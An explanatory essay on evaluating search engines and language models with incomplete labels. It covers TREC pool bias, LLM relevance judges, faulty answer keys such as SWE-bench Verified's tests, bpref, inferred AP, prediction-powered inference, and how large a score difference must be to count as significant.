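### The run that found 405 documents alone

In 2005 TREC built a collection called AQUAINT from 1,033,461 news articles. Raters judged the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs, on 50 topics that earlier systems had found difficult. TREC had used the same topics before, with a collection about half the size. For each topic, a system from the company Sabir Research collected the 250 terms that occurred most often in the relevant documents of the older collection, tuned their weights, and searched the new articles with them.

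Sabir's run scored slightly above the median, yet it put 2,750 documents into the pool, of which about 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. Buckley and colleagues had never seen such a high proportion in TREC's main collections. Earlier runs with many unique relevant documents had usually been among the best in their year and had used people to filter the results by hand. When Buckley and colleagues deleted the 405 documents, the run's MAP fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of almost a quarter. The next largest drop was 12 percent, and the remaining runs lost 8 percent or less.

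To find the cause, they measured how often the words in a topic's title occur in a set of documents. On their scale, 1 means every document contains every title word. The known relevant documents in AQUAINT averaged 0.72, compared with 0.59 for the same topics in the older collection. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. The relevant documents that only Sabir found averaged 0.53.

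Buckley and colleagues attribute this to the size of the collection. Most search engines rank documents that contain the title words first, and a larger collection has more of them. Suppose a small collection has 40 articles that contain both "textile" and "imports", and a large one has 400. A pool that stops at rank 55 includes all 40 in the small collection, plus 15 other articles. In the large collection, articles with both title words fill the whole pool, so the rater sees no relevant articles that use "cloth" or "foreign fabrics" instead. Sabir's run reached such articles because it took its search terms from relevant documents rather than from the title.

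TREC's web collections of 2004 and 2005 had 25 million pages and pools 85 to 100 documents deep. Title words were even more common in their known relevant documents, at about 0.89 and 0.90. The 2005 collection still did fairly well on Zobel's test, with an average drop of 3.9 percent. Buckley and colleagues attribute this to the blind spot, since the pooled runs all emphasised title words and none worked like Sabir's. The evidence of bias in the web collections is therefore circumstantial.

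Unjudged documents can only lower a new method's score, so published claims that it beats the pooled systems remain sound. But inventors may well have dropped methods that were better and did not appear to be, and no published record would show it. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a system that matches concepts instead of particular words, which is roughly what neural search engines later did.

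### Are old collections fair to neural search engines?

Many neural search engines turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and compare them, so they can match a question about cars with a page about automobiles. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) points out that most test collections were built before such systems existed, so their pools include no results from them. If neural systems find relevant documents that keyword systems miss, the neural systems' scores on the old collections will be too low.

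Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this on the TREC-8 collection of 1999. They produced five new runs, three from neural systems and two from BM25, the keyword formula. They pooled the top 50 documents from each of these runs and from 52 old runs that had never been pooled, and had NIST raters judge the 3,842 documents that had not been judged before. Only 158 were relevant, and no run had found more than 23 of them, fewer than one for every two topics. Adding the new labels hardly changed the order of the 134 runs, with a Kendall's tau of 0.993 between the old and new rankings by MAP.

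The neural runs in this test were not strong. Their developers had trained them on other data, and two of the three scored below plain BM25, so a better neural system might have found more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues concede this but think a large effect is unlikely, because a system would be badly underrated only if it found many such documents and ranked them above most of the known relevant ones. They limit their claim to TREC-8 and collections built similarly.

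The TREC 2021 Deep Learning collection turned out much worse. It had 11.9 million documents, nearly four times as many as the year before (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*). Raters began with the top ten documents from each run, and software then learned from their labels which documents to show them next. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, reports that this process had produced acceptable collections in 2019 and 2020. In 2021, more than half of the documents that raters read were relevant for 40 of the 57 topics, and the money ran out while raters were still finding more relevant documents.

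Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, conclude that nobody can fairly score new systems on this collection. They also consider measures based on recall unreliable even for the runs that went into the pool. Measures of only the first few results don't help, because so many documents were relevant that systems easily got perfect scores. One run had a relevant document in first place for all 57 topics. The usual checks on a collection's quality also failed, because they work by comparing systems' scores.

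These results are compatible. They depend on whether the raters judged most of the relevant documents, which depends on the size of the collection, the judging budget, and the systems.

| Collection | Documents | Judged per topic | Relevant, among those judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 (1999) | about 525,000 | about 1,740 | 5% |
| AQUAINT (2005) | 1.03 million | 756 | 17% |
| TREC web (2005) | 25 million | 906 | 23% |
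| Deep Learning (2021) | 11.9 million | 229 | over 50% for 40 of 57 topics |

The last column helps show whether the pool missed many relevant documents. A rater who rejects 95 of every 100 documents has probably seen most of the relevant ones. If half of what the rater reads is relevant, many more relevant documents are almost certainly outside the pool.

The organisers repaired the collection the next year partly by choosing different questions. Raters dropped a query if at least half of the first hundred or so passages they read for it were relevant (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*). They also judged only one of each group of near-identical passages, and stopped judging whole documents separately. This left 76 queries, and the organisers were more confident that others could reuse the labels. But the collection now provides little evidence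 about questions with many good answers, which people probably ask often. *Too many Relevants* suggests instead defining relevance more strictly, to separate the best documents from the merely acceptable.

### Having a language model judge whatever is new

Evaluators leave documents unjudged because raters are expensive. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) propose having an LLM judge label every document that any system returns. When a new system arrives, the judge labels only the documents that no earlier system returned and reuses the old labels for the rest. The team, from the bank JPMorganChase, used this method to compare 62 versions of a search engine for financial news. The comparison took 766,350 judgments and cost about $800, whereas judging each version separately would have taken about 3.8 million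 judgments.

They also tested the method on four public datasets with 11 systems, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. To imitate classical pooling, they removed the documents that only one family of related systems had found, counted them as not relevant, and ranked the systems again. Across the six families, this reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems on TREC-COVID (medical papers), 8 on FiQA (financial questions), 1 on FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) and none on Natural Questions. Labelling the missing documents corrected all 19 reversals.

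That result is weaker than it sounds, because Nelson and colleagues seem to have counted errors against the ranking from the judge's own complete labels. If so, restoring the labels had to restore the ranking. A more informative comparison is with the ranking from human labels. Tau between the two rankings by nDCG was about 0.8 on three datasets and 0.56 on TREC-COVID, which has by far the most thorough human labels. The judge ordered 12 of the 55 pairs of systems on TREC-COVID differently from the human raters, whereas the imitation of classical pooling had reversed 10. By the team's count, however, only seven of the disagreements across the four datasets were clear differences, and most were between systems too close for the human labels to separate reliably.

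The method depends on the judge recognising relevant documents that are unlike those other systems find. The judge's errors must also affect all systems about equally, which is the condition under which rankings stay reliable despite careless human raters. Nelson and colleagues say that this is approximately true, but their figures leave some doubt. On FiQA, replacing the human labels with the judge's raised BM25's nDCG by 74 percent but one neural system's by only 29 percent. The human labels cover fewer than three documents per query, so they may have underrated BM25. But the judge may also give too much weight to matching words. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, cite an experiment in which LLMs accepted irrelevant passages as relevant after words from the query were inserted at random.

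The judge must also stay the same. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different labels to 27 percent of the items in the TREC-COVID pool, although the system rankings were similar. If a provider retires the judge model partway through an evaluation, a different model will judge the systems added later. Even a perfect judge labels only what some system has returned, so the recall figures are still too high.

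Using a model to fill only the gaps in a set of human labels can introduce bias. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this on collections for conversational search, in which a user asks a series of related questions. For each system in turn, they removed the human labels from documents that only that system had retrieved and had GPT-3.5 label those documents instead. The more human labels a system's top ten results had lost, the further the system ended up from its proper rank. GPT-3.5 tends to be more generous than human raters, so a new system with many unlabeled documents is judged more generously than competitors whose documents have human labels. For such systems, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues recommend having GPT-3.5 relabel the whole pool of documents.

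A smaller model, Llama-3.1, ranked new systems more accurately when it supplied the missing judgments. This is puzzling because, when prompted in the same way, it agreed with human raters hardly more often than chance would predict. When Voorhees had an LLM relabel the TREC-8 pool, the runs that moved most in the ranking were those in which people had helped with the searching. One fell 74 places out of 129. This is a bad sign for this particular use of LLM judges, because those runs had found the most documents that other systems missed and are therefore the most important to score correctly when correcting for pool bias.

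### Correct answers that are not in the key

When people grade a language model's responses directly, they read every response, so there is no pool and no pool bias. But they can rarely reuse old labels, as Nelson and colleagues did to save 65 to 80 percent of their judgments, because a new language model hardly ever repeats an earlier one's text. Grading the tenth model on 500 prompts therefore takes as much work as grading the first. Voorhees says the question-answering tasks that TREC ran from 1999 had the same problem, and that evaluating them was expensive because nobody could use the old judgments to score a completely new run.

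An answer key makes reuse possible again, but it brings back the pool's flaw, because the grading program marks every answer outside the key as wrong. If the key lists La Paz as the capital of Bolivia, a model that answers Sucre, the constitutional capital, loses the point. Similarly, a response graded against a list of facts that a good answer should contain gets no credit for an important fact that nobody listed.

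A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to report progress. Each problem gives the model a real issue from an open-source Python project and asks it to change the code. A program then runs hidden tests, taken from the project's own fix, which serve as the answer key. Some of these tests accept only changes that closely resemble the original programmer's, so they wrongly reject other changes that solve the problem.

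OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six software engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that were not in the problem description, and so rejected many changes that worked. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so if a model solves the problem but gives its function another name, the tests crash and the model fails.

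OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model often failed them, so the rate of faults in the full set is probably lower. Still, the faulty 59.4 percent amounts to 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure real progress.

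The faulty tests also don't affect all models equally. A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the name the tests require. On one problem, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software, which the tests required and the description did not. A pool similarly favours systems that resemble its contributors, and here the contributor is the programmer who wrote the fix. Search researchers could conclude that a new search engine that won despite pool bias was better, but a new language model may win on faulty tests because the answers were in its training data.

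OpenAI recommended that developers move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem. Human reviewers found that 249 of its 731 public tasks (34 percent) were broken, and overly strict tests were again one of the main causes. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

This happened even though three experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. Recognising a correct solution that a model has already written is much easier than imagining all the correct solutions to a programming problem. TREC's method has an advantage because its raters judge what the systems return. The makers of an answer key can do the same by collecting the answers of several different models, having a rater check each distinct answer that the key rejects, and adding the correct ones. They would need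 to repeat this for each new model, as Nelson and colleagues do for each new search engine. It works well for short answers, because models often give the same ones. For code, the rater has to decide whether the tests are at fault and rewrite them if so.

If there are too many rejected answers to check, a random sample from each model will show whether the answer key is unfair to one of them. Suppose model A scores 800 out of 1,000 against the key and model B scores 780. Raters check a sample of the rejected answers and find that 10 percent of A's and 25 percent of B's were correct. The corrected totals are about 820 for A and 835 for B, which puts B ahead. The raters should also check a sample of the accepted answers, because the key may have accepted some wrong ones, and a correction that only adds points would favor the model with more rejected answers.

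## How much can be estimated from a few human judgments?

When labels are missing, the simplest way to score a system is to count every unjudged output as bad. Search researchers have also tested leaving unjudged documents out of the score, judging a random sample and estimating the rest, judging only the documents that decide a comparison, and reporting how much the missing labels could change the result. With a few thousand well-chosen judgments, evaluators can often rank a group of search engines nearly as well as with the tens of thousands that TREC collects.

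Another option is to have an LLM judge label every output and have people measure its error on a few of them. This saves less human work than one might hope, particularly when the model being graded is strong.

### Skipping what nobody judged

Average precision treats a document that a rater rejected exactly like one that no rater has read. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure that separates them. Bpref, short for binary preference, uses only judged documents and penalises a system for each rejected document that it ranks above a relevant one. If raters have accepted $R$ documents for a topic, then

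$$\mathrm{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1-\frac{n_r}{R}\right)$$

The sum covers the relevant documents $r$ that the system returned, and $n_r$ is the number of rejected documents ranked above $r$, capped at $R$.

In the previous section's example, raters accepted d1, d2 and d5 and rejected d3 and d4. System B returned d2, d4 and d1. For B, d2 earns 1 and d1 earns 1 − 1/3 because the rejected d4 comes before it, so B's bpref score is 1.67/3, or 0.56. System D returned d6, which nobody had read, followed by d1 and d2. Bpref skips d6 and gives D a score of 2/3, which ties it with A for first place, whereas average precision had tied it for last.

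Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by deleting judgments at random from three TREC collections and ranking the systems again. They used a variant, bpref-10, that is more stable when a topic has only one or two relevant documents. On TREC-8, Kendall's tau with the original ranking stayed above 0.9 until only a quarter of the judgments were left. On the noisiest collection, it stayed above 0.9 until half were left. Rankings by mean average precision changed sooner.

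In 2007 Tetsuya Sakai suggested a simpler method, deleting the unjudged documents from each system's results, closing the gaps, and applying any ordinary measure to the condensed list. *Evaluation*, lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, reproduces his results. With a random 10 percent of the labels from one Chinese collection, about 2.5 percent of the pairs of systems differed by a statistically significant amount under ordinary average precision, compared with a little over 10 percent under bpref and over 20 percent under measures on condensed lists.

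Random deletion is a lenient test, however, because the unjudged documents that a new system finds are not a random sample. The slides also reproduce a harsher test from *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, by Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues. For each of 20 research groups, they removed the judgments on documents that only that group had found. The group's runs then fell by as many as 10 places out of 42 when ranked by average precision. They rose by as many as 14 places when ranked by bpref, and by as many as 22 when ranked by precision over the first 20 judged documents, which is a condensed-list measure.

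System D shows why this happens. Its average precision would be 0.75 if a rater accepted d6 and 0.39 if the rater rejected it. Bpref and the condensed list skip d6 while it is unread, so they give 0.67 either way. Most of what search engines return is irrelevant, so skipping unread documents mostly hides a new system's mistakes. Buckley and Voorhees had warned that bpref might not be fair to a sufficiently novel system.

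It therefore makes sense to calculate the score both ways. A new system that wins even when its unread documents count as irrelevant is better on that collection, and one that loses even on condensed lists is probably worse. If the two scores give different winners, the evaluator needs more judgments. It also makes sense to calculate both scores when a language model evaluation drops the answers its graders could not decide on, since those answers may well be worse than average.

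### Judging a random sample of the pool

*Inferred AP*, by Yilmaz and Aslam, estimates the average precision that a system would get if raters read the whole pool. It treats average precision as the average result of a random experiment. The first step is to pick a relevant document at random and find where the system ranked it. The second is to pick a rank at random from the top of the list down to that document, and record 1 if the document there is relevant and 0 if not. A relevant document that the system missed counts as 0. Since average precision is the average of these results, it can be estimated from a sample of them.

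Raters read a random sample of the pool. For each relevant document in the sample, at rank $k$ in the system's list, the estimated precision is

$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\left(\frac{d}{k-1}\cdot\frac{rel}{rel+nonrel}\right)$$

Here $d$ is how many of the $k-1$ documents above rank $k$ belong to the pool, and $rel$ and $nonrel$ are how many of those $d$ documents raters have judged relevant and not relevant. (Yilmaz and Aslam add a small constant to both counts so that the fraction is defined when raters have judged none.) Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10, eight of the nine documents above it are in the pool, and raters have judged four of those eight and found three relevant. The estimate is 1/10 + 9/10 × (8/9 × 3/4), or 0.70.

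On TREC-8, with a 5 percent sample of about 87 documents per topic, inferred average precision had a typical error of 0.046, compared with 0.197 for bpref, which does not try to estimate average precision. Its advantage in ranking systems was smaller, with a tau of 0.84 against 0.81 for bpref. At 30 percent, the typical error fell to 0.019 and tau rose to 0.92. Estimating each system's score to within a few hundredths is evidently easier than putting systems with similar scores in the right order.

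Choosing at random which pooled documents raters read favours no system, but it doesn't remove pool bias, because the formula still counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant. The evaluator also needs to know which unread documents were in the pool, and someone who has only the published labels may not know this.

### Judging only what separates the systems

A random sample includes many documents that don't help determine which system is better. *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman, 2006) instead has software choose each document by how much its label could change the comparison. At first, a document's weight depends on the difference between the reciprocals of its two ranks. If one system ranks it 1st and the other 50th, the difference is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. If they rank it 3rd and 4th, the difference is 1/3 − 1/4, or 0.08. As labels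 come in, the software also accounts for how each document would combine with those already judged.

After every judgment, the software calculates the probability that the leading system would still lead if raters read everything, assuming each unread document has an even chance of being relevant. Judging can stop when that probability reaches 95 percent.

Six volunteers wrote 60 topics and used the method to compare eight retrieval runs on them. Each worked for two and a half hours, and together they made 2,200 judgments, whereas pooling the top 100 documents from each run would have required 18,537. The ranking matched the one that the same systems had received on 200 older topics with full judgments, except that the bottom two swapped places. The average confidence over all pairs of systems was 96 percent. The order was already right after 250 judgments, but the calculated confidence was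 then only 71 percent, so the volunteers could not have known that it was safe to stop.

The even-chance assumption is far too high, since raters accepted only 38.5 percent even of the documents they were shown. It also narrows the range of scores. The estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.19, while full judgments on the older topics had given scores from 0.11 to 0.30. The method can be used to tell which system is better, but its estimates should not be taken as the systems' actual scores.

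The idea carries over well to language models when the answers are short. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions and give the same answer to 850. Those 850 can't affect which model is more accurate, so a rater only needs to check the other 150. If A is right on 80 of them, B on 50 and neither on 20, then A leads by exactly 3 percentage points. A random sample of 150 questions would include only about 22 on which the models differ. However, judging only the 150 disagreements doesn't establish A's overall accuracy, which could still be 90 percent or 40 percent.

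### Putting a limit on the missing part

Rank-biased precision makes it possible to calculate how much the unread documents could add to a score. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, derived it from a simple model of a user, who reads the first result and then goes on from each result to the next with probability $p$. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, gives the formula as

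$$\mathrm{RBP}=(1-p)\sum_i r_i\,p^{\,i-1}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. Each rank therefore has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. Adding the weights of all the ranks without a label gives the residual, which is the most that the missing labels could add.

With $p$ at 0.8, the first rank has a weight of 0.20, the second 0.16 and the third 0.128. All the ranks below 10 have a combined weight of 0.107. Suppose raters have read an old system's first ten results and judged those at ranks 1, 2 and 5 relevant. In a new system's first ten, the results at ranks 1, 4 and 6 have been judged relevant, those at ranks 2 and 8 have not been read, and the other five have been judged not relevant. Nobody has read anything below rank 10 for either system.

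| | Score from known relevant documents | Residual | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| New system | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.37 | 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.31 | 0.68 |

Under the usual practice, the old system wins by 0.44 to 0.37. The residuals show that the new system could be well ahead, and that the document at rank 2 accounts for half of the uncertainty. If a rater reads that document and accepts it, the new system's score rises to at least 0.53, almost the highest score the old system could get.

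Lu, Moffat and Culpepper point out in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that average precision and nDCG offer no such easy limit. Both depend on the whole set of relevant documents, so finding another can lower the scores of systems that missed it, as d6 did. Lu and colleagues advise researchers who use these measures to also report a measure like rank-biased precision, as a warning when labels are too sparse.

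A residual is the most that unread documents could add to a score, and they usually add much less. Park estimates the likely effect by assuming that every unread document has the same probability of being relevant. If that probability is 20 percent, raters have read the top ten results for each of 50 queries, and $p$ is 0.8, the documents at ranks 11 to 100 would add about 0.02 to the average score, give or take 0.004, compared with a maximum of 0.11. This narrower range is reliable only if the 20 percent is accurate, though, and a better system will have more relevant documents among those nobody has read.

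Language model evaluators can use the same kind of limit. If raters accept 720 of a model's answers, reject 180 and leave 100 unjudged, the share of good answers lies between 72 and 82 percent. Another model that scores 75 percent with all its answers judged might be better or worse.

### Correcting an LLM judge with human labels

The evaluator can also have a model label the documents that no person has judged. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each topic on labels from the one person who had judged it. With as few as 128 human labels per topic, these classifiers produced more reliable system rankings than prompting LLMs or treating unjudged documents as irrelevant. The researchers tested only topics with plenty of relevant documents. On a collection of news articles, an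 average of at least a quarter of the documents marked relevant by the classifiers trained on smaller samples were irrelevant, yet these labels count towards a system's score the same as human labels.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues published in 2023, uses the human labels to measure and subtract the judge's error. The judge labels all $N$ answers, people label a random $n$ of them (the set $L$), and the estimated share of good answers is

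$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L}(H_i-J_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the judge's verdict on answer $i$ and $H_i$ the human's, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The first term is the judge's average over everything. The second is the average gap between human and judge on the answers that both have labelled.

Suppose a judge accepts 8,000 of a model's 10,000 answers, and people label 400 of them at random:

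| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 272 | 8 | 280 |
| Human rejects | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

On these 400, people accept 70 percent and the judge accepts 81 percent, a difference of 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from 80 percent gives a corrected estimate of 69 percent. Its 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in 95 of 100 such studies, is plus or minus 3.7 points. The 400 human labels alone give 70 percent, plus or minus 4.5 points. Without the judge, it would take nearly 600 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

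The correction works because the human and the judge usually agree, so the gap between them varies less from one answer to the next than the human label does. With a bad enough judge, the gap varies more, and the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the judge by how closely it tracks the humans. Here the weight would be about 0.7, and the 400 human labels would give about the same precision as 640 without the judge.

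People must label a random sample of the same model's answers. If they label only the answers the judge was unsure about, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels applies only to those answers. The correction also treats the human labels as correct, so if raters mistake a fluent wrong answer for a good one, the estimate also counts it as good.

### Why a judge saves least on the best models

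In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 correct ones. Every accepted answer is then correct, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, the evaluator would need about 560 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone.

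If the judge's verdicts have correlation $\rho$ with the truth, the best correction reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$. The next table applies this to a judge that is right about 90 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of wrong answers.

| Model's true accuracy | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 60% | 370 |
| 90% | 610 |
| 97% | 830 |

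The judge is equally good in every row, but when only 3 percent of the answers are wrong, most of the answers it rejects are correct. Its verdicts are then much less useful for estimating how many errors the model makes. A developer will therefore save the most labels on weak models and the fewest on a new model that may be better than any available judge.

The limit depends on how well the judge grades answers, which may differ from how well it could answer the questions itself. A judge that can see the correct answer or run a program's tests may be much more accurate than the model it grades, and can then save more than half of the human judgments. The limit is more worrying when the judge has only its own knowledge to rely on.

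### Reporting a corrected score

A judge's raw score can be both very precise and wrong. In the example with 10,000 answers, the judge's own 80 percent has an interval of less than one point either way, and the true figure is probably around 70. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Chungpa Lee and colleagues give a correction and an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's errors as well as about the answers tested. It solves the error model used earlier for careless raters for the true share of good answers:

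$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

In the example, the judge accepts $q$ = 80 percent of all answers, wrongly rejects $m$ = 8/280 of the good ones and wrongly accepts $f$ = 52/120 of the bad ones. The resulting estimate is that 68 percent of answers are good. The interval is about 6 points either way, wider than with the 400 human labels alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from $f$, which is estimated from only 120 bad answers. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labels between good and bad answers to narrow the interval.

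*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this kind of correction with prediction-powered inference and works out when the latter is more precise. Prediction-powered inference is clearly more precise in the example because it uses the 70 percent acceptance rate from people's judgments of a random sample, which the error-rate formula does not use.

The formula is attractive because it doesn't need a random sample of the new model's answers. An evaluator could measure $m$ and $f$ once, on old answers, and apply them to each new model, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. Suppose a new model also gets 70 percent right, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge accepts 55 percent of them instead of 43. With the old error rates, the formula would put the new model at about 77 percent. Its interval wouldn't account for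 this error, because it allows for chance in measuring the old rates but not for a change in them.

Anyone who publishes a score from an LLM judge should therefore report the raw score, the corrected score with its uncertainty interval, the number of human labels used for the correction, and which models' answers those labels were for.

### Deciding in advance what the labels are for

TREC could rank its systems with far fewer judgments than it pays for, but it wants a test collection that others can reuse. A company choosing between two search engines doesn't need a reusable one, so the method of Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman suits it well.

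A small set of labels can be misleading when reused for a purpose it was not chosen for. Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman tested reuse by leaving out each of their eight systems in turn. The omitted system always ranked in its correct place or one place away, next to a system that was statistically indistinguishable from it. This is encouraging, but the eight were ordinary search engines of the time and probably found many of the same documents.

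Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* that evaluators check what share of a new system's top results already have labels before trusting its score. A system that misses most of the known relevant documents is very likely bad, whatever else it returned, but one that finds many of them and also returns many unlabeled documents could be good or bad.

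The same choice arises with the 150 questions on which models A and B disagreed. Checking only those questions minimized the work of comparing A with B. If model C arrives later and disagrees with A on 200 questions, many will probably be among the 850 that nobody checked. A random sample would have been worse for comparing A with B, but it would have given an estimate of each model's accuracy and a fair set of questions for C.

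An evaluator can favor questions that help compare the models and still estimate each model's accuracy by choosing questions at random with unequal probabilities. For example, raters could check a random half of the questions on which the models disagree and a random 5 percent of the rest. In the accuracy estimate, each checked question from the first group then counts 2 times and each from the second counts 20 times. This only works if somebody fixes and records the probabilities before the raters start.

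For longer answers, the evaluator can reuse the questions, correct answers and rater instructions, but not the labels. The budget for a leaderboard meant to last should therefore include a few hundred new human labels for each model added.

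## How large must a difference in scores be?

Even when every label is correct, a comparison depends on which topics or questions are in the test, and a different set might favour the other system. Search researchers have measured how often that happens. With TREC's usual 50 topics, a lead of less than about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is weak evidence that one search engine is better than another. The same statistics apply to language models, but their scores have more sources of random variation, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and an LLM judge can mark the same answer differently.

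### Comparing systems topic by topic

Some topics are harder than others for every search engine. In TREC's Query Track of 1999, groups ran many phrasings of the same 50 topics. *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2015) quotes the track coordinators' conclusion that topics were "extremely variable" and systems "only somewhat variable". If evaluators tested two systems on different topics, the difference in topic difficulty could easily outweigh the difference in system quality.

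They therefore run both systems on the same topics and subtract one score from the other on each topic, which removes the difficulty that the systems share. If the differences have standard deviation $s_d$ over $n$ topics, the standard error of their average is

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if two equally good systems would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. This requires an average difference of about two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the gaps are:

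| Topics | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Suppose each system's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the two systems were tested on separate sets of 50 topics, the gap between their scores would have to be about 0.10. It would take about 156 topics per system to detect a gap as small as 50 shared topics can detect.

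A test that rarely raises false alarms can still miss most real improvements. If a new search engine is truly better by 0.02, an experiment with 50 topics, the usual number at TREC, will find a statistically significant improvement only about one time in ten. Finding it four times in five would take nearly 800 topics. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen saw this problem in 1975, when they planned an "ideal" test collection. According to Sakai (2016), they considered fewer than 75 topics "of no real value" and 250 "minimally acceptable".

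With enough topics, even a trivial difference in scores becomes statistically significant. Spärck Jones's rule of thumb was that a difference above 0.05 is noticeable and one above 0.10 is material.

### Trying again with new topics

Researchers can check these calculations by splitting a collection's topics in two and seeing whether both halves give the same winner. Zobel did this in 1998 with the TREC-5 topics, looking for pairs of runs in which one was significantly better on the first half but no better on the second. Ferro and Sanderson (2024) report in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous* that he found 7 such pairs in about 4,500 comparisons.

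The risk of a reversal depends on the measure. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, confirmed the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better. But precision over the first 30 documents gave the wrong winner about twice as often as average precision, probably because it doesn't account for the order of those documents or for anything ranked below them. For precision over the first ten documents, which suits web search, they recommended many more than 50 queries or a very large difference in scores.

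Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, then estimated how the risk of a reversal depends on the number of topics and the size of the gap in scores. They repeatedly drew two separate sets of topics and counted how often the sets disagreed about which of two runs was better. They discarded the worst quarter of the runs, since almost any test can identify a very bad system. Splitting a collection of 50 topics gives two sets of at most 25, so they had to extrapolate to larger sizes. The error rates were higher than they had expected. With 50 topics, two runs had to differ by about 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision to keep the risk of a reversal below 5 percent.

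In 2005 Sanderson and Zobel argued that using a fixed threshold for the score difference made experiments look less reliable than they are, because it ignores how consistent the lead is across topics. A significance test accounts for this, and they found that the t-test predicted the winner on new topics much better than the size of the gap alone. They also recommended using more topics with fewer judgments for each, for the same total judging effort.

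A result that only just reaches significance can easily fail to replicate. Suppose system A leads system B by a barely significant 0.057 on 50 topics, and we know nothing else about the two systems. The difference between the leads measured in two such experiments has a standard error of 0.04, so B has about an 8 percent chance of leading on a new set of 50 topics. The chance that A's lead will be significant again is only about one in two. Failure to replicate such a result is therefore weak evidence that the first experiment was wrong.

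### Choosing a significance test

*A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Smucker, Allan and Carterette, 2007) compares five tests on 18,820 pairs of TREC runs. In its worked example, over 50 topics, system A has a mean average precision of 0.258 and system B has 0.206.

The randomisation test is the easiest to follow. If the systems were identical, it would be chance which of the two scores on each topic belonged to A. A computer therefore swaps the labels on a random selection of topics, recalculates the gap and repeats this 100,000 times. In the example, 1,380 of the shuffles produced a gap of at least 0.052 in either direction. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large between identical systems, is 0.0138.

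| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Average difference, recalculated on topics redrawn at random | 0.011 |
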